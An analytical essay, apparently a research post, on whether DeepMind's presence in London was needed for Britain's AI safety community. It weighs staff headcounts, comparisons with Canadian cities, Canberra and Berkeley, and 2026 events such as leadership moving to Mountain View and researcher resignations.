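AISI would probably still have opened in 2023 if DeepMind had been a Californian company, because ministers were reacting mainly to ChatGPT. Sunak would still have wanted Britain to lead on something after Brexit, but he would have had no leading laboratory to point to, and the government would have had trouble finding technical staff. A Google policy fellow argues in an article for CEPA that hiring from DeepMind and other laboratories helped the institute win the companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, attributes its success to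 early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. DeepMind's presence in London is relevant mostly to the staffing.

Officials found London's supply of staff insufficient. When AISI had 30 people in London, it planned a San Francisco office to reach the "wealth of tech talent available in the Bay Area", according to CoStar News' *British Government's AI Safety Branch Plans First US Hub in San Francisco*. In the same statement, officials described the largest AI laboratories as headquartered in both cities. This was true of London only because of DeepMind, so they evidently thought the company's presence was worth advertising.

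If DeepMind had never existed, the field would have developed differently. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google's control of DeepMind. Without that rivalry, OpenAI might have started later or not at all, and ChatGPT might have come later. Conjecture's founders came from a collective that built language models like OpenAI's, so their company would probably have been delayed as well. Legg expected people to take the risks seriously only when they saw progress in AI, and slower progress would have meant fewer safety researchers everywhere.

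Britain's rank might have held up fairly well in this slower world. Oxford had one of the few institutes that took AI safety seriously before companies entered the field, and the field was so small that a handful of philosophers made up a large share of it. It is therefore much safer to conclude that Britain would have had fewer safety researchers than that its share of the field would have been smaller.

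The 2025 headcount allows a rough test of Britain's rank. Suppose that without DeepMind in London, Britain had lost all 40 of the company's staff in the count, all 75 at AISI, and the combined 49 at Apollo, Conjecture, LISA and the London campaign group ControlAI. This is harsher than any likely outcome, since the government and several of these groups' founders had their own reasons for being there. Britain would still have had 123 people, or 11 per cent of the world total if the others had found safety jobs abroad. If half the staff of AISI and the independent groups had stayed, Britain's share would have been about 17 per cent.

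Even with just the 123, Britain would still be second in this count, ahead of the European Union's AI Office, with 50 people listed, and the listed Chinese organisations, with about 45. But 101 of them work on governance and other non-technical subjects, mostly at GovAI and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Only 22 would be technical staff, less than 4 per cent of the world's technical total, and 15 of those belong to the doubtful Cambridge entry.

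The test relies on the assumption that GovAI would have grown to 40 people without a leading AI company nearby. Some of its staff may have joined because DeepMind's success made AI governance look urgent, though a DeepMind in California would probably have had the same effect on them.

### Other cities

Canada is the best comparison, because it had strong centres of machine learning but no DeepMind of its own. Three of the field's most influential researchers built groups there: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Richard Sutton in Edmonton. Yet the only plainly Canadian organisation in the 2025 headcount is LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montreal, which started that year and has 10 people. By ETO's count, Canada produced 1,486 safety papers to Britain's 2,471. That gap is modest compared with the gap in dedicated staff, so Canadian academics evidently studied the subject,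 but the country lacked organisations that employed people to work on it full-time.

The Canadian cities suggest that good machine-learning departments don't create a safety community by themselves. But these cities also lacked anything like FHI, so they don't establish that a company would have made the difference. DeepMind opened offices in Edmonton and Montreal in 2017, and neither city became a centre of safety research. A branch office may have too little influence, or safety research may need people who already care about safety.

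Canberra also had safety-minded researchers, including Legg's former supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who later taught at the Australian National University. Leike and Everitt were among his doctoral students there. Both went to DeepMind in London, and Hutter later joined too. The headcount lists no organisation in Canberra. Of these cities, Canberra offers the best evidence that DeepMind's location mattered, because DeepMind drew researchers from there to London. But Canberra is a small capital far from other centres of AI research, and ambitious graduates might have left anyway, as Leike first went to Oxford before joining DeepMind.

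Berkeley is the best example of a safety community that began without a leading AI company. MIRI started in 2000 and later settled there, long before OpenAI opened across the bay in San Francisco, and a few donors and a committed group of writers were enough to start the community. Oxford had a similar base of donors and writers, so Britain could plausibly have developed a safety community without DeepMind.

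Berkeley's later growth, however, supports the case that DeepMind mattered. Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, MATS, Constellation, FAR and METR, which tests what AI models can do, all started there between 2021 and 2023. In the headcount, they have 98 technical staff between them, while MIRI and Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre, which are older, have 10 each. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were building large language models nearby, and Bay Area donors had become much richer. Apparently a safety community can start without an AI company nearby, but it may need one to grow large.

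London and the five other cities are too few to separate these causes. They differ in wealth, immigration rules and size as well as in their AI companies, and almost any pattern among six places will fit several explanations. They also aren't independent cases, since DeepMind gained at Canberra's expense. A more useful comparison would be a city with a leading laboratory but no early safety institute. Beijing comes close, with several leading AI companies and few organisations on the safety lists, but those lists are least reliable for China.

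### A partial test in 2026

A leadership change in August 2026 hinted at the effect a move to California might have. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory from Mountain View. He did not receive the chief executive's title and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

The shift to California had begun earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View within the previous year, taking oversight of Gemini with him. Hassabis had spent about a year handing over Gemini and consumer products. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Mountain View, and staff described a constant "background pressure" in that direction. Google disputed this. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis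 and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

Most of DeepMind's managers may well still work in London, even though the person who decides what happens to Gemini works in California. That person's location probably matters more for safety research. The London team now mainly studies large models, and decisions about those models determine which safeguards it can test and how much computing power it gets.

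Google then moved an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. This is a serious concern for anyone who relies on Google to judge its own products. But the team is apparently separate from the smaller AGI safety group, and there is no public account of how many of the transferred staff work in London. The transfer changes whom they report to but does not by itself move any jobs abroad.

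In September, two DeepMind safety researchers announced that they had resigned. Josh Engels, of the AGI safety team, warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety and alignment, wrote that AI could kill everyone. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that he thought AI might be advancing faster than research on aligning it.

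Neither man's reported warning was about London. Their resignations also fit a wider pattern, since a developer named Jacob Coxon had publicly criticised his former employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, earlier that month. A worried researcher might have left DeepMind in September 2026 even if its managers had been based elsewhere.

Britain may not even have lost Chughtai. 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he remained hopeful that people could develop AI safely and that his LinkedIn profile lists BlueDot Impact as his employer. BlueDot, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety, was one of LISA's first members in London. If Chughtai works there, he is still part of the London safety community.

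The London union is also still seeking recognition. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service, but the two sides disagree about which staff the union should represent. Some employees told Nolan they now expect American managers to be less accommodating.

In spring 2026, DeepMind's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic announced new offices in King's Cross, close to DeepMind and Meta, according to 150sec's *London Kings Cross* (2026). Anthropic has already hired several prominent DeepMind scientists from London, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers who are unhappy at DeepMind can therefore change employer without moving house.

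The new offices make Britain less dependent on DeepMind, but the announcements are weak evidence about safety research because they don't indicate how many people will work on safety. Most of the work could be sales or general engineering. Both companies are also American, so decisions about their London staff will still come from San Francisco.

Apollo Research is expanding from London to San Francisco. In 2026 it advertised every open role in both cities, with visa sponsorship. London's independent groups can evidently grow without leaving the city, but they still want to be near the American companies. Apollo tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would probably have expanded to San Francisco even if DeepMind had kept all its power in London.

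The August change is too recent to judge. Researchers have leases, children at school and shares that they can't sell yet, so a slow departure would barely have begun. Even if London keeps its safety researchers after DeepMind's decline, that may be because DeepMind had already brought them together. A stable number of researchers in 2027 would therefore show that Britain no longer needs DeepMind, but much less about whether it needed the company in 2016.

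### Was DeepMind necessary?

The best case for calling DeepMind necessary covers only technical safety. From 2016, it gave technical researchers in Britain well-paid jobs alongside people building advanced AI systems. FHI offered an alternative for a while, but Oxford stopped it from hiring in 2020. Conjecture started in late 2021 and AISI in 2023, so for more than a year, a technical researcher who wanted a permanent safety job in Britain had few options apart from DeepMind.

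Without those jobs, the argument continues, the researchers would have gone to California or left the field. AISI would then have had few people to hire in 2023, companies like Apollo would have had less reason to open in London, and the city would have looked more like Toronto. The Canadian universities show that academic strength does not make up for missing jobs, and Canberra shows how readily safety researchers will follow a company. Small losses in 2016 could have become large ones ten years later, because each new organisation brought people to the city and made the next one easier to start.

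This argument explains why DeepMind's 14 per cent share of the headcount may understate its influence. Its weakness is that it assumes nobody else would have provided the jobs. Google might have opened its own AI laboratory in London, or OpenAI might have come earlier to hire the British graduates who would otherwise have gone to DeepMind. A donor could also have paid for a technical institute in Oxford or Cambridge. Hassabis thought American companies were overlooking British talent in 2010, but they would probably have noticed it eventually.

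The opposing case starts with the parts of Britain's position that have little to do with DeepMind. Oxford researchers were studying AI risk before DeepMind was founded, and the university's governance programme produced GovAI. The founders of CSER, Conjecture and Apollo had other backgrounds and motives, and the government acted after an American product alarmed it. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) lists further advantages that don't depend on one company. British universities train many AI researchers, who often stay in the country where they studied. Foreign researchers can work in English, and Britain has visas to attract them. Britain would have had all of these advantages even if Hassabis had accepted Thiel's preference for California.

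Britain would still rank second in the 2025 headcount without DeepMind, AISI and the main independent London groups, which supports the view that its position would have held. Berkeley also shows that a safety community can form before an AI company arrives. But Britain would keep second place almost entirely through governance and philosophy. Apollo, Conjecture and LISA also all started after DeepMind had been hiring safety researchers in London for at least five years. Their founders could benefit from being in a city where people already did this work, even if they had never worked at DeepMind.

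DeepMind therefore seems to have been less necessary for Britain's overall rank than for its technical safety research between about 2016 and 2021. Without DeepMind, Britain might well have had only a handful of technical safety researchers in those years. Whether DeepMind was necessary after 2021 is much harder to judge, because the rise of ChatGPT and the money that followed would probably have brought some safety jobs to any large English-speaking city with good universities.
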